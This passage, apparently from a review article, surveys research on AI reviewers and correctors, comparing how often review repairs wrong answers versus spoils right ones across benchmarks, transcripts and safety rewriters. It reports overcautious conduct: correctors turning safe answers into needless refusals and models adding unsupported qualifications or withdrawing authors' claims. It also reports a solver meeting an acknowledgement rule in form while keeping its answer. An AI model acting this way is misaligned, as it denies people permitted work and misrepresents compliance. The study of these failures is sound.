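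The benefit was less consistent on a harder part of the benchmark, contributed by members of the public. There, the same reviewer and prompt raised accuracy on no-tool tasks from 77.6% without review to 83.6%, but accuracy on tool tasks fell from 79.2% to 78.5%. Much of the reviewer's benefit came from stopping the agent from calling a tool when none was suitable.

#### Longer tasks

Ta and colleagues also tested review on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Review by GPT-4o with the minimal prompt raised the average pass rate from 48.7% to 55.8% over three runs. All of the gain came from the telecom tasks, where the rate rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. The rate fell slightly on the airline tasks (42.0% to 40.7%) and barely changed on the retail tasks (62.9% to 62.6%). A prompt written for this benchmark raised the average less,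 to 52.9%.

The reviewer also changed the kinds of mistakes the agent made. Policy violations, such as booking a flight without first checking for seats, fell from 31% of failures to 18%. Needless talk, or "over-verbalization", rose from 10% to 27% because the reviewer again objected to responses that contained only a tool call.

These percentages are shares of failures, and the total number of failures also changed. If they describe the reviewer that reached 55.8%, over-verbalization rose from about 5% to 12% of all tasks, while policy violations fell from about 16% to 8%. Choosing the wrong tool caused about 10% of all tasks to fail both with and without review, even though its share of failures rose from 19% to 22%.

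Review also increased the average time for a BFCL request from 1.27 to 7.87 seconds (6.2 times as long), and the slowest 5% took more than 22 seconds. The average τ²-Bench conversation went from 159 to 384 seconds (2.4 times as long). Ta and colleagues consider review more practical for long tasks that need accuracy than for large numbers of quick requests.

### Does the 3:1 ratio mean that review helped?

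Ta and colleagues present their helpfulness and harmfulness measures as a way to tell whether a reviewer does more good than harm. Whether the measures can show this depends on what the percentages are shares of, and the paper gives two incompatible definitions of each. The main text defines helpfulness as the share of all test cases in which the agent was wrong and the reviewer corrected it. The abstract, also published on Apple's website, defines it as the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer corrected. Harmfulness likewise changes from a share of all cases to a share of correct responses.

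The main text's definition is inconsistent with the accuracies. Without review, the agent was wrong on about 9% of the tool tasks and 15% of the no-tool tasks, so no reviewer could have corrected errors in 36.8% of all cases.

The abstract's definition makes helpfulness the recovery rate and harmfulness the damage rate. With the o3-mini reviewer and an initial accuracy of 90.9%, the net change would be:

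0.091 × 0.368 − 0.909 × 0.117 ≈ 0.033 − 0.106 = −0.073

The fix and damage rates imply that review would lower accuracy by about seven percentage points, to below 84%, but the reported accuracy with review was 91.8%, slightly higher than the 90.9% without it. To break even from 90.9%, the share of wrong answers the reviewer fixes would have to be about 10 times the share of correct answers it makes wrong. If it makes 11.7% of correct answers wrong, even fixing every error wouldn't be enough.

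The experiment that produced the ratios doesn't report its own accuracy without review, so the 90.9% comes from another part of the paper. But a different starting accuracy wouldn't solve the problem. If review spoils 11.7% of right answers, 88.3% is the most that can be right afterward, even when every answer started out right. Any wrong answers at the start would lower that figure, because the reviewer fixes only 36.8% of them. The reported 91.8% and 91.0% are both above this limit, so the two rates almost certainly don't describe the same set of cases as the accuracies.

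Perhaps Ta and colleagues calculated both percentages only for cases in which the reviewer objected. A ratio of 3.1:1 would then mean about three fixes for every break, which fits a rise in accuracy. The paper doesn't confirm this, and its published figures aren't enough to work out the denominators. The accuracies are still evidence that the reviewer helped on BFCL's no-tool tasks, but readers can't use the 3:1 ratio to predict what the reviewer would do elsewhere.

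The net gain from corrections depends heavily on a model's initial accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's recovery and damage rates in *SIRIS* (36.5% and 11.2%) are nearly the same as o3-mini's helpfulness and harmfulness, but GPT-5.6 Sol gained 12 percentage points because about half of its first choices were wrong.

### Other problems with the ratio

The ratio of helpful to harmful corrections can be calculated from counts or from rates, and the two can differ greatly. In *SIRIS*, GPT-6 Astra fixed 14 of its 21 wrong choices and spoiled one of its 153 right ones, a ratio of 14:1 in counts and about 102:1 in rates. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a ratio of almost 11:1 in rates but less than 1:1 in counts. A count ratio above 1 always means that accuracy rose, but a rate ratio has to be compared with the initial accuracy to show whether it did.

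Both versions of the ratio are unstable when the reviewer spoils few correct choices. If GPT-6 Astra had spoiled one more, its ratios would have halved to 7:1 and 51:1. The ratio is undefined when the reviewer spoils none, as with Grok 4.5, which fixed only two choices. Zhang found no changes in correctness when OLMo-3-7B reviewed 1,319 math answers, because the model was instructed to keep an answer unless it found a definite error.

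The ratio also doesn't reflect the overall improvement from review. GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 16 choices and broke one, a ratio of 16:1 and a net gain of 15 right choices. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 31 and broke ten, a ratio of only about 3:1 but a net gain of 21. An operator who chose by the ratio would pick Luna and get less improvement, though also fewer new errors.

*When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) studies image models that accept corrections from human experts. It finds that a model can have a lower damage rate, and so appear safer, simply because it responds less to every correction, including useful ones. It recommends reporting the useful gain and the absolute risk on the same cases.

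The ratio gives every error the same weight, whether it is a misspelled name or the deletion of the wrong database, so an operator has to decide separately how much each kind of error matters.

### What to report

The net change and the four counts avoid most of these problems, and readers can calculate any of the other measures from them. The table shows the minimum to report, with GPT-5.6 Sol's results from Hwang and colleagues as an example. A study of critics should add uptake, and a study of agents should add the extra time and the severity of the new errors. An operator can collect the same figures in a small pilot before turning a reviewer on.

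| What to report | Why it matters | Example: GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different items, and attempts at each | Repeated attempts aren't independent evidence | 58 problems, three attempts each |
| Scoring rule, including missing answers | A format repair can look like a correction | The choice must match the design that the unaltered simulator ranks best; a missing choice is wrong |
| What the review adds | Extra time or information can cause a gain without any criticism | A second turn by the same model, which could open files it had skipped |
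| All four counts | They reveal fixes and breaks that cancel out | 79 right-right, 10 right-wrong, 31 wrong-right, 54 wrong-wrong |
| Initial accuracy | It determines how many items review can fix or spoil | 89 of 174 (51.1%) |
| Recovery and damage rates, with denominators | A percentage alone can have several meanings | 31 of 85 (36.5%) and 10 of 89 (11.2%) |
| Break-even error rate | It shows when review would start to do more harm than good | 23.6%, against an initial error rate of 48.9% |
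| Net change, with a paired test or confidence interval | It shows the size of the effect and whether it could be chance | 21 more right choices (+12.1 points); the test must allow for repeated attempts |

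## Does finding more errors lead to better final answers?

Finding an error improves the final answer only if the solver, the model whose work is under review, then replaces the wrong answer with a right one. The reviewer may miss the error, the solver may leave the answer unchanged, or the solver may change it to another wrong answer. For answers that start out wrong, these steps multiply:

recovery rate = recall × uptake × repair success

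Uptake here is the share of flagged wrong answers that the solver changes, and repair success is the share of those changed answers that are right. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of wrong answers, the solver changes a third of those it flags, and a fifth of the new answers are right. Review then fixes only 6% of the errors.

### One solver, three reviewers

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, by Faizan Tanveer, follows every rejection through these steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed all 100 solutions without the answer key: Gemini, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once in response to the criticism.

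| | Gemini (self-review) | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Of these, changed by the solver | 32 of 41 | 24 of 27 | 0 of 2 |
| Of these, now right | 9 of 32 | 12 of 24 | – |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 52 |
| Of these, changed by the solver | 3 of 18 | 0 of 1 | – |
| Of these, now wrong | 3 of 3 | – | – |
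| Right answers after review | 58 | 64 | 52 |

Self-review caught 85% of the errors but raised accuracy by only six percentage points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.146). gpt-oss-20b caught 56% and raised accuracy by 12 points (*p* = 0.0005). Better detection would hardly have helped self-review. If it had caught all 48 errors and the later steps had succeeded at the same rate, it would have fixed about 10 or 11 answers instead of nine. If half of the changes it made to wrong answers had been correct, as with gpt-oss-20b, it would have fixed 16.

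Llama failed at the first step, finding errors. For example, it approved a solution that gave 6 when the correct answer was 133, and restated the solution's reasoning in fluent prose. Its reviews changed none of the final answers and doubled the amount of text the system had to process.

The two stronger reviewers differ most clearly in false alarms. Self-review rejected 17 right answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected none that self-review accepted. The evidence that they differ in repair is weaker. Gemini changed 35 answers after self-review, and 9 of them became right. It changed 24 after review by gpt-oss-20b, and 12 became right. This difference could be chance (*p* = 0.096). gpt-oss-20b may have written more useful criticism, or it may have caught errors that were easier to fix.

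This was a small test with one solver, one round of revision and only problems with numerical answers. The difference between 64 and 58 right answers isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.238). 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable because they ran into a usage limit, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. The model's true recall may therefore be higher than 56%, but it may also have raised more false alarms than were counted. To save space, all the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have led them to reject some work that was complete.

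### When a low damage rate misleads

Self-review fixed nine answers and spoiled three, a ratio of 3:1 that looks reassuring. The ratio leaves out the 15 right answers that the reviewer rejected and the solver kept. If the solver had changed all 18 of the right answers that self-review rejected, and every change had spoiled the answer, the final score would have been:

52 + 9 − 18 = 43

That is nine fewer right answers than without any review. Even if the solver had also fixed the nine wrong answers it left unchanged after a rejection, the score would only have returned to 52.

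Tanveer calls the solver's tendency to keep its answers "revision inertia". The solver changed 78% of the wrong answers that self-review rejected, but only 17% of the right ones. In some of the 15 cases it may have reworked the problem and reached the same answer, which would be a sensible response to bad criticism. Either way, the solver prevented the damage, so the low damage rate is no evidence that the reviewer was good. A solver that changed its rejected answers more often could do much worse with the same reviewer.

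*When Lower Harm Misleads* sets out an audit for this problem. One of the image models that it covers looks at a breast ultrasound, predicts features such as the shape and margin of a lump, and uses them to judge whether the lump is malignant. If an expert corrects a feature, the model recalculates its diagnosis. The audit tracks the model's loss, a score that rises as the model gives less probability to the right diagnosis. It averages the increases and decreases over the same set of corrections, but keeps them apart:

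loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

Harm is the average increase in loss over all corrections, with those that improve the diagnosis counted as zero. Useful gain is the average decrease over all corrections, with those that make the diagnosis worse counted as zero.

The paper compares a model trained to do well on average after corrections with one trained for the worst case. When both started from the same predictions, the worst-case model had lower harm in all 21 comparisons, but its useful gain was lower by a larger amount each time. On one set of images, harm was 0.039 lower and useful gain 0.073 lower, so the loss after correction was 0.034 higher. The comparisons share images and models, so the 21 results aren't independent.

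Harm can also fall because a model starts out worse. In tests on bird photographs, a training penalty for harmful corrections reduced harm but raised the loss with all 80 sets of features tested. Almost all of the increase in loss was present before any correction. The audit therefore reports the starting loss as well as harm and useful gain.

The same accounting works for answers that are either right or wrong. The gain is the number of wrong answers fixed, and the harm is the number of right answers broken. In Tanveer's experiment, gpt-oss-20b and Llama both had a damage rate of zero, but one fixed 12 answers and the other fixed none.

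### Correct criticism that changes nothing

A much larger experiment found low uptake of criticism from a more precise reviewer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to work together on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one system, a planner divided the problem, a solver answered it, and a separate reviewer approved the answer or sent it back with criticism. In the other, three equal copies discussed a shared answer and submitted it only when all three approved. Both systems could try again if an automatic checker rejected the submitted answer.

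| | Separate reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms that pointed to a real error (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Correct criticisms after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct criticisms after which the answer became right | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False alarms after which the right answer stayed | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was right more often, but the solver usually kept its answer anyway. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the system still submitted the old one. But the solver's tendency to keep its answers also protected more right answers from false alarms.

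The group discussion corrected more answers than the separate reviewer, but only part of that gap arose because answers changed more often after correct criticism. When such criticism did change an answer, the new one was right about 15% of the time with the separate reviewer and 31% in the group discussion. The discussion also generated about 54% more text, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

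Yang and colleagues tried to raise uptake in the reviewer system. When they required the solver to acknowledge each criticism, uptake fell from 33.6% to 17.5% and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. The solver could satisfy the new instruction by writing an acknowledgement and submitting the same answer. When they instead put the criticism directly into the text the solver was working from, accuracy rose to 86.3%, but uptake was 22.7%, still below the original 33.6%. The improvement therefore can't have come simply from the solver acting on correct criticism more often.

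Repeating the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 27B on 835 of the problems gave stronger evidence against judging a system by uptake alone. The group discussion again had much higher uptake than the separate reviewer (74.2% against 9.2%), but this time its final accuracy was lower (58.7% against 65.6%). On first submissions, the group scored 38.3%, while a Gemma model working alone scored 42.5%. The group may have adopted bad suggestions as readily as good ones, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

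The formula for the break-even error rate, *d*/(*r* + *d*), shows why more uptake isn't always better. If a solver becomes equally more willing to change right and wrong answers, and the quality of its revisions stays the same, the recovery rate *r* and the damage rate *d* grow in the same proportion, so the break-even rate doesn't change. The extra uptake then increases whatever net benefit or harm the review was already causing.

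#### Why solvers keep wrong answers

Solvers can fail to use criticism even when it comes from a model that has been given the right answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave several models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini used the official answer, and the worked solution if there was one, to write feedback that didn't reveal the answer. On competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% accuracy with this help, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Yet every model fell short of the accuracy it could have reached by using all the good feedback.

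Jiang and colleagues had another model sort the questions that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten attempts. Depending on the test and the version of Claude, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. This category covers failures of both uptake (ignoring the feedback) and repair (trying to follow it and failing). On multiple-choice questions, however, models often kept choosing the same one or two wrong options, which suggests that they resisted the feedback. The researchers found no consistent link between this resistance and a model's confidence in its first answer or its likely familiarity with the subject. Generating 25 new answers and discarding any that the model had already tried helped, but didn't close the gap.

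A model may be less likely to change its earlier answer if it can see that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it either an answer said to come from another model or no new information, and let it choose again. Gemma changed its choice in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden.

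Hiding the first answer might therefore increase uptake, but not necessarily accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave contradicting advice more weight than its stated accuracy justified, so a solver that can't see its first answer may be more likely to abandon a correct one. The study used two-option questions with no written criticism, and the effect could be much larger or smaller when a solver revises a long piece of work.

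#### Programmers as the second step

Whether people act on a criticism depends on trust and convenience as well as on whether the criticism is right. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) traced code suggestions in 300 open-source projects. Programmers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions.

Incorrect suggestions explain only part of the low figure. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that received a reply but were not adopted. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in another 16.4%. In 24.0%, the programmer fixed the problem differently, so the criticism was probably useful even though the proposed code wasn't. Most AI comments got no reply, and those may have been ignored for different reasons.

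*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) looked at valid comments, which removes false alarms from the comparison. Programmers changed their code after 60% of valid human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. Tools that attached comments to specific pieces of code did better than those that commented on a whole file or change.

OpenAI's code reviewer has much higher uptake. Trębacz and colleagues report that code changes addressed 53% of its comments on code written by people and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by the company's coding agent. They count any change that addresses the comment, whereas Zhong and colleagues count only cases in which the programmer adopted something close to the suggested code. So the two results don't show how much of the difference comes from the quality of the reviewers.

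### Replacing one wrong answer with another

Even when a solver acts on correct criticism, its new answer is often wrong too. In Tanveer's experiment, when the solver changed a wrong answer, the new answer was also wrong in 23 of 32 cases after self-review and in 12 of 24 after review by gpt-oss-20b.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied how five models revised their answers to four sets of mathematics and science questions. The models either reviewed their own answers or debated with copies of themselves. In 14 combinations of model, test and method, 53% to 94% of the changed answers were wrong. The lowest rate was for Gemini 2.5 Flash in debates on graduate-level science, and the highest was for Llama-3.2-1B in debates on grade-school mathematics.

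Nilayam and colleagues record a detection whenever a model changes its answer, even if it never identified an error and only calculated differently the second time. An error that the model noticed but left in place doesn't count. Their detection rate is therefore closer to uptake than to recall. It varied widely between models with similar starting accuracy. In debates on difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed 9.2% of its answers and Gemini changed 1.3%.

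The range of 53% to 94% also includes some right answers that became wrong. The paper reports that these were fewer than 2% of all changes, but its accuracy figures imply a much larger share in at least one case. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to the graduate-level science questions, it changed 21.7% of them, and about a third of the new answers were right. Those corrections alone would have raised accuracy by about seven points. Instead, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, so the review must have lost right answers worth about nine points. Unreadable replies could explain some of the loss, but they made up less than 6% of the replies. The range fairly describes how often changed answers ended up wrong, but it overstates how often models fail to correct answers that were initially wrong.

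Miscorrections leave accuracy unchanged, so a high rate of them doesn't mean that review does harm on balance. In debates on competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that majority voting among the three copies produced much of this gain. Adding more rounds can improve accuracy even while most revisions are wrong, because a few successful repairs can still outnumber the right answers lost, although Nilayam and colleagues argue that it can't. Miscorrection does use up time, and a person may trust the new answer more because it has been reviewed.

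Models can also correct errors that they fail to detect when asked to check for them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave older models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and tested detection and correction with separate prompts. GPT-3.5 recognized 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognized 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, probably because the request to check and correct the solution led it to solve the problem again. Asking the two models to locate the error first, and then giving them that location as a hint, cut both correction rates roughly in half. A third model, DeepSeek-Chat, corrected eight of its 30 errors with the hint and five without it, but the sample is too small to show a real improvement. Li gave the models only wrong solutions, so the results don't show how often GPT-3.5 would have rejected right ones, or how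 many right answers Claude 3 Haiku would have changed to wrong ones by solving the problems again.

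## How often do correctors damage work that was already right?

Some correctors spoil almost none of the correct answers they review, while others spoil more than three-quarters. The rate depends heavily on the task and on whether the corrector has evidence it lacked the first time.

### Models revising their own answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which self-review cut GPT-4's right answers from 191 to 183. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one round of self-review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The review must have spoiled nearly half of the right answers, or more if it also fixed some wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to look for problems nudges it toward another option, and that the wrong options in this test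 often look relevant.

Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction on the same questions, but they had used the answer key to stop the model from revising right answers. With that help, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Another reported gain came from an incomplete first prompt. In a rerun of one writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with the original prompts. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

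Those models are now several generations old. Zhang's tests, from September 2026, cover 29 open models but none of the leading commercial ones. Each model answered a question and then reviewed its own answer without any new information. The questions came from GSM8K, which has math problems; BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage; and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. The table shows how many models' accuracy fell, stayed the same or rose.

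| Task | Models | Accuracy fell | No change | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 3 | 14 |

Twelve of the 20 drops in accuracy on BoolQ were smaller than one percentage point, so some could be due to chance. The largest was 61 points, from 91.4% to 30.5%, for Mistral's coding model Devstral-2. Random guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the model must have either switched many right answers to wrong ones or written replies that the scoring program couldn't read. Zhang counts unreadable replies as wrong.

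Llama-3.1-8B made the largest gain on the math problems, even though it spoiled nearly a fifth of its right answers. It began with 230 right answers out of 1,319. Review fixed 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones, a net gain of 25.5 percentage points. Because the damage rate of 19.1% is based on only 230 answers, its 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 24%.

The size of the gain may reflect the test more than the model's ability to correct itself. The starting score of 17.4% is suspiciously low, since the older Llama3-8B started at 71% on the same problems in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Zhang's settings varied between models, and at least one model had to fit its answer into 256 tokens, which could cut off a worked solution. If a similar limit cut off Llama-3.1-8B's first answers, many of the 381 repairs were unfinished solutions that the model completed on its second try.

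Llama-3.1-70B had the opposite result on BoolQ. Its damage rate was only 5.4%, but it started with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones. It made 159 right answers wrong and fixed 122 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

#### Prompts that push for a change

Zhang also tested five review prompts on 11 models, keeping each model's first answers to the BoolQ questions the same across prompts. One prompt neutrally asked the model to check its answer, two encouraged it to keep the answer, and two encouraged it to switch if it saw any plausible weakness. On average, all five lowered accuracy, the neutral prompt least. The more forceful prompts to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

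This is expected on a yes-or-no test where most models start above 80% accuracy, because every switch either fixes a wrong answer or spoils a right one. A model with 85% accuracy that switched answers at random would spoil about 85 for every 15 it fixed. A prompt that makes a model switch more often therefore does harm unless the model is good at telling which of its answers are wrong.

#### Answers that are easy to check

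Self-review can do very little damage when a model can check its answer step by step. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of task, including SAT, BBEH (difficult reasoning problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). In SAT, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. This can be very hard, but checking the values only takes substitution.

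The published damage figures are shares of all questions, and none exceeds 13.25%. Dividing them by each model's initial accuracy gives the damage rates in the table, which are often much higher. The last two columns cover multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | Damage rate: SAT | Damage rate: BBEH, multiple choice | Damage rate: Humanity's Last Exam | Accuracy before and after: Humanity's Last Exam |
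|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 35% | 63% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 38% | 77% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | under 1% | 8% | 63% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | under 1% | 23% | 52% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on the first two tests, 2.5 on the last) | 0% | 3% | 27% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more than three-quarters of its right answers but still ended with a higher score, because it had few right answers to begin with. Many of those were probably lucky guesses, and a model that guesses again will not necessarily guess right. The high damage rates on this test may therefore not mean that the models abandoned answers they could reliably get right.

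The prompts also differed. On SAT the models gave a revised answer directly, while on the other two tests they first wrote a critique, which may have encouraged changes. But gains also varied by problem type within BBEH, where the procedure was the same. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily each type of BBEH problem could be checked, and self-review helped more on the types rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65).

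Some tasks have no right answer, such as the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A model that changes nearly every answer can't be picking out the weak ones, so an operator can detect this problem from the replacement rate without knowing which clues were good.

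### Correcting transcripts with and without the recording

In longer texts, a corrector can repair one word and damage another. Researchers can count both in speech transcripts by comparing each word with a reference transcript. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed recordings and then corrected its own drafts, using either the text alone or the text and the recording. It also corrected transcripts from a separate speech recognizer. The table shows the share of error-free transcripts to which Gemini added at least one error.

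| Recordings | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Other system's transcript, text only | Other system's transcript, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-voiced Russian science sentences | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

In the transcript of one medical recording, the text-only corrector changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". Gemini, which had the recording, left the phrase unchanged. Both phrases are plausible, and nothing in the text shows which one the doctor used. A corrector that sees only text has to rely on what people usually say, so it is most likely to damage words that are unusual but right.

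The instructions also differed between the two versions, but this probably doesn't explain the extra damage, because the text-only prompts were stricter. The one for Gemini's own drafts told it to leave a fragment unchanged if unsure. The percentages for the audiobooks and medical dictation are less certain than those for the science sentences, because they come from few error-free transcripts and include changes that affect only spelling.

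#### What the usual error rate hides

Researchers usually judge transcripts by word error rate, which divides the number of wrong, missing and extra words by the number of words in the reference. Kudryavtsev and colleagues split the change in this rate into three parts, each measured as a share of the reference words:

improvement = words repaired − words damaged + extra words removed

When Gemini corrected its own medical drafts, access to the recording reduced damage by 1.72 percentage points. But it also reduced repairs by 0.74 points, and Gemini left more extra words in place, which added another 1.08 points of error. The overall error rate was therefore almost the same with and without the recording, even though Gemini damaged far fewer good transcripts with it.

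Many of the extra words were harmless. The reference transcript has "postoperative" as one word, so the formula counts "post operative" in a draft as an error and an extra word. The text-only corrector got credit for joining such pairs. The formula also misses miscorrections. In one case, the text-only corrector replaced a misspelling of oxiconazole, an antifungal drug, with "oxycontin", an opioid. Both versions count as one wrong word, although the second could be much more dangerous.

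#### Why new evidence matters

Access to the audio raised the share of words that Gemini repaired in the other system's medical transcripts from 2.06% to 3.31%, but it led Gemini to repair fewer words in its own drafts. Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that the audio was new evidence only for the other system's transcripts, because Gemini had already used it to write its own drafts. The prompts may explain part of the rise, since the text-only prompt for the other system's transcripts did not allow Gemini to add or delete words.

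Some correctors damage correct transcripts even with the audio. OpenAI's GPT Audio introduced errors into 21.3% and 31.4% of the error-free transcripts in two of the three collections. Mistral's open model Voxtral rarely changed anything when it corrected its own drafts from text alone. With the audio it made more repairs, but it damaged correct transcripts more often in some tests and less often in others. The evidence that audio prevents damage therefore comes from one model that made many changes without the audio.

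New evidence can also help a corrector of agents' work. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rewrote the replies of eight other models. It could read the record of the agent's work, so it could define an unexplained name or replace a reference with the content it pointed to. The share of replies that failed fell from 52% to 36%, and it fell even for strong models, from 72% to 47% for Claude Opus 5 and from 25% to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are net figures, so the rewriting may have spoiled some good replies while fixing a larger number of bad ones.

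### Rewriting answers to make them safer

A safety corrector can remove the harmful part of an answer and keep the rest, whereas a blocking filter rejects the whole answer. An early example is *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small model that rewrites the answers of larger ones. To discourage needless changes, Ji and colleagues first trained it to copy answers and then to improve them.

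The medium-sized Aligner made answers safer and more helpful on average. However, on a set of harmful questions, it made answers less helpful for two models that had already had safety training, by 5.7% for Llama2-7B-Chat and 6.6% for Llama2-70B-Chat. Harmlessness rose by only 4.1% for the larger model. The small and large versions of Aligner caused no such losses, so this is weak evidence that rewriting harms answers from models that are already safe.

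Newer correctors often have an explicit way to leave an answer alone. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) prompts the corrector to return an empty reply if the answer contains no harm. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate assessor that sends only flagged answers to the rewriter and leaves the rest unchanged. With this design, the share of safe answers that get worse can't exceed the assessor's false-alarm rate.

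When the assessor wrongly flags an answer, though, the damage could be severe. The same assessor checks each rewrite, and if it still flags the text after a set number of attempts, the user gets a refusal. Suppose it flags the answer to the school caretaker for naming bleach and ammonia. The rewriter would probably have to remove those names to pass the check, and if it kept them, the caretaker could get a refusal.

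A corrector that leaves safe answers alone also keeps needless refusals, since a refusal is safe. This may partly explain a result in *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), where GPT-4o was told to keep safe answers and rewrite unsafe ones. On a test of over-sensitivity, it left more refusals than a method that influenced the model as it wrote.

#### Too little change or too much

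A rewrite of offensive text can leave some of the harm in place or remove the writer's point along with the harm. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) compared two prompts for rewriting 60 offensive English texts. One marked the harmful words and asked the model to change only those, while the other let it rewrite the whole sentence. Thirty-one people compared each pair of results without knowing which prompt had produced which.

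People most often chose the broad rewrite for 39 texts and the local edit for 15, with no clear winner for the other six. The most common reason for choosing the broad rewrite was that the local edit left too much harm (36% of those choices), and the most common reason for choosing the local edit was that the broad rewrite changed too much (42%). All of the texts needed some change, so the study can't measure how often either prompt would damage acceptable ones.

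A single automatic score can favor either method, depending largely on the weights the developer chooses. Park scored half the pairs by a weighted mix of reduced toxicity and similarity to the original. The local edit won 87% of the pairs when only similarity counted and 23% when only toxicity did.

#### Changing the answer while the model writes it

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe TRACE, a method that intervenes while a model is writing its answer instead of rewriting the finished text. It is unrelated to the comparison of 18 filters with the same name. The method first learns 800 recurring patterns in the model's internal signals and identifies which of them appear more often in harmful answers. It then checks the signals at each token and, if they match a harmful pattern, shifts them toward the nearest harmless one.

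On one set of prompts, the method edited Qwen3-8B's internal signals at about 63% of the tokens in answers that would otherwise have been harmful, and at about 11% in safe ones. The model may still choose the same word after an edit. On prompts that had originally produced harmful answers, the share of harmful answers fell from 87.3% to 30.6%. On prompts that had originally produced safe answers, the refusal rate rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%. A method that pushed every answer toward refusal eliminated the harmful answers but raised this refusal rate to 96.5%.

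A garbled answer doesn't count as a refusal, so Garg and colleagues also ran a basic check of text quality on 200 safe answers. With the chosen setting for Qwen3-8B, 11 answers that had passed the check failed it after the intervention. For InternLM3-8B, 26 did, which exceeded the researchers' own limit of 20. A stronger setting for InternLM3-8B would have cut harmful answers further but raised the number of new failures to 33.

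### Cautious changes that improve the work

Many kinds of writing have no answer key to show whether a change did damage. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 AI models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, recent GPT models added qualifications that the original paragraph didn't support. GPT-6 Astra added the most and withdrew 7.9% of the authors' claims, while no other model withdrew more than 1%.

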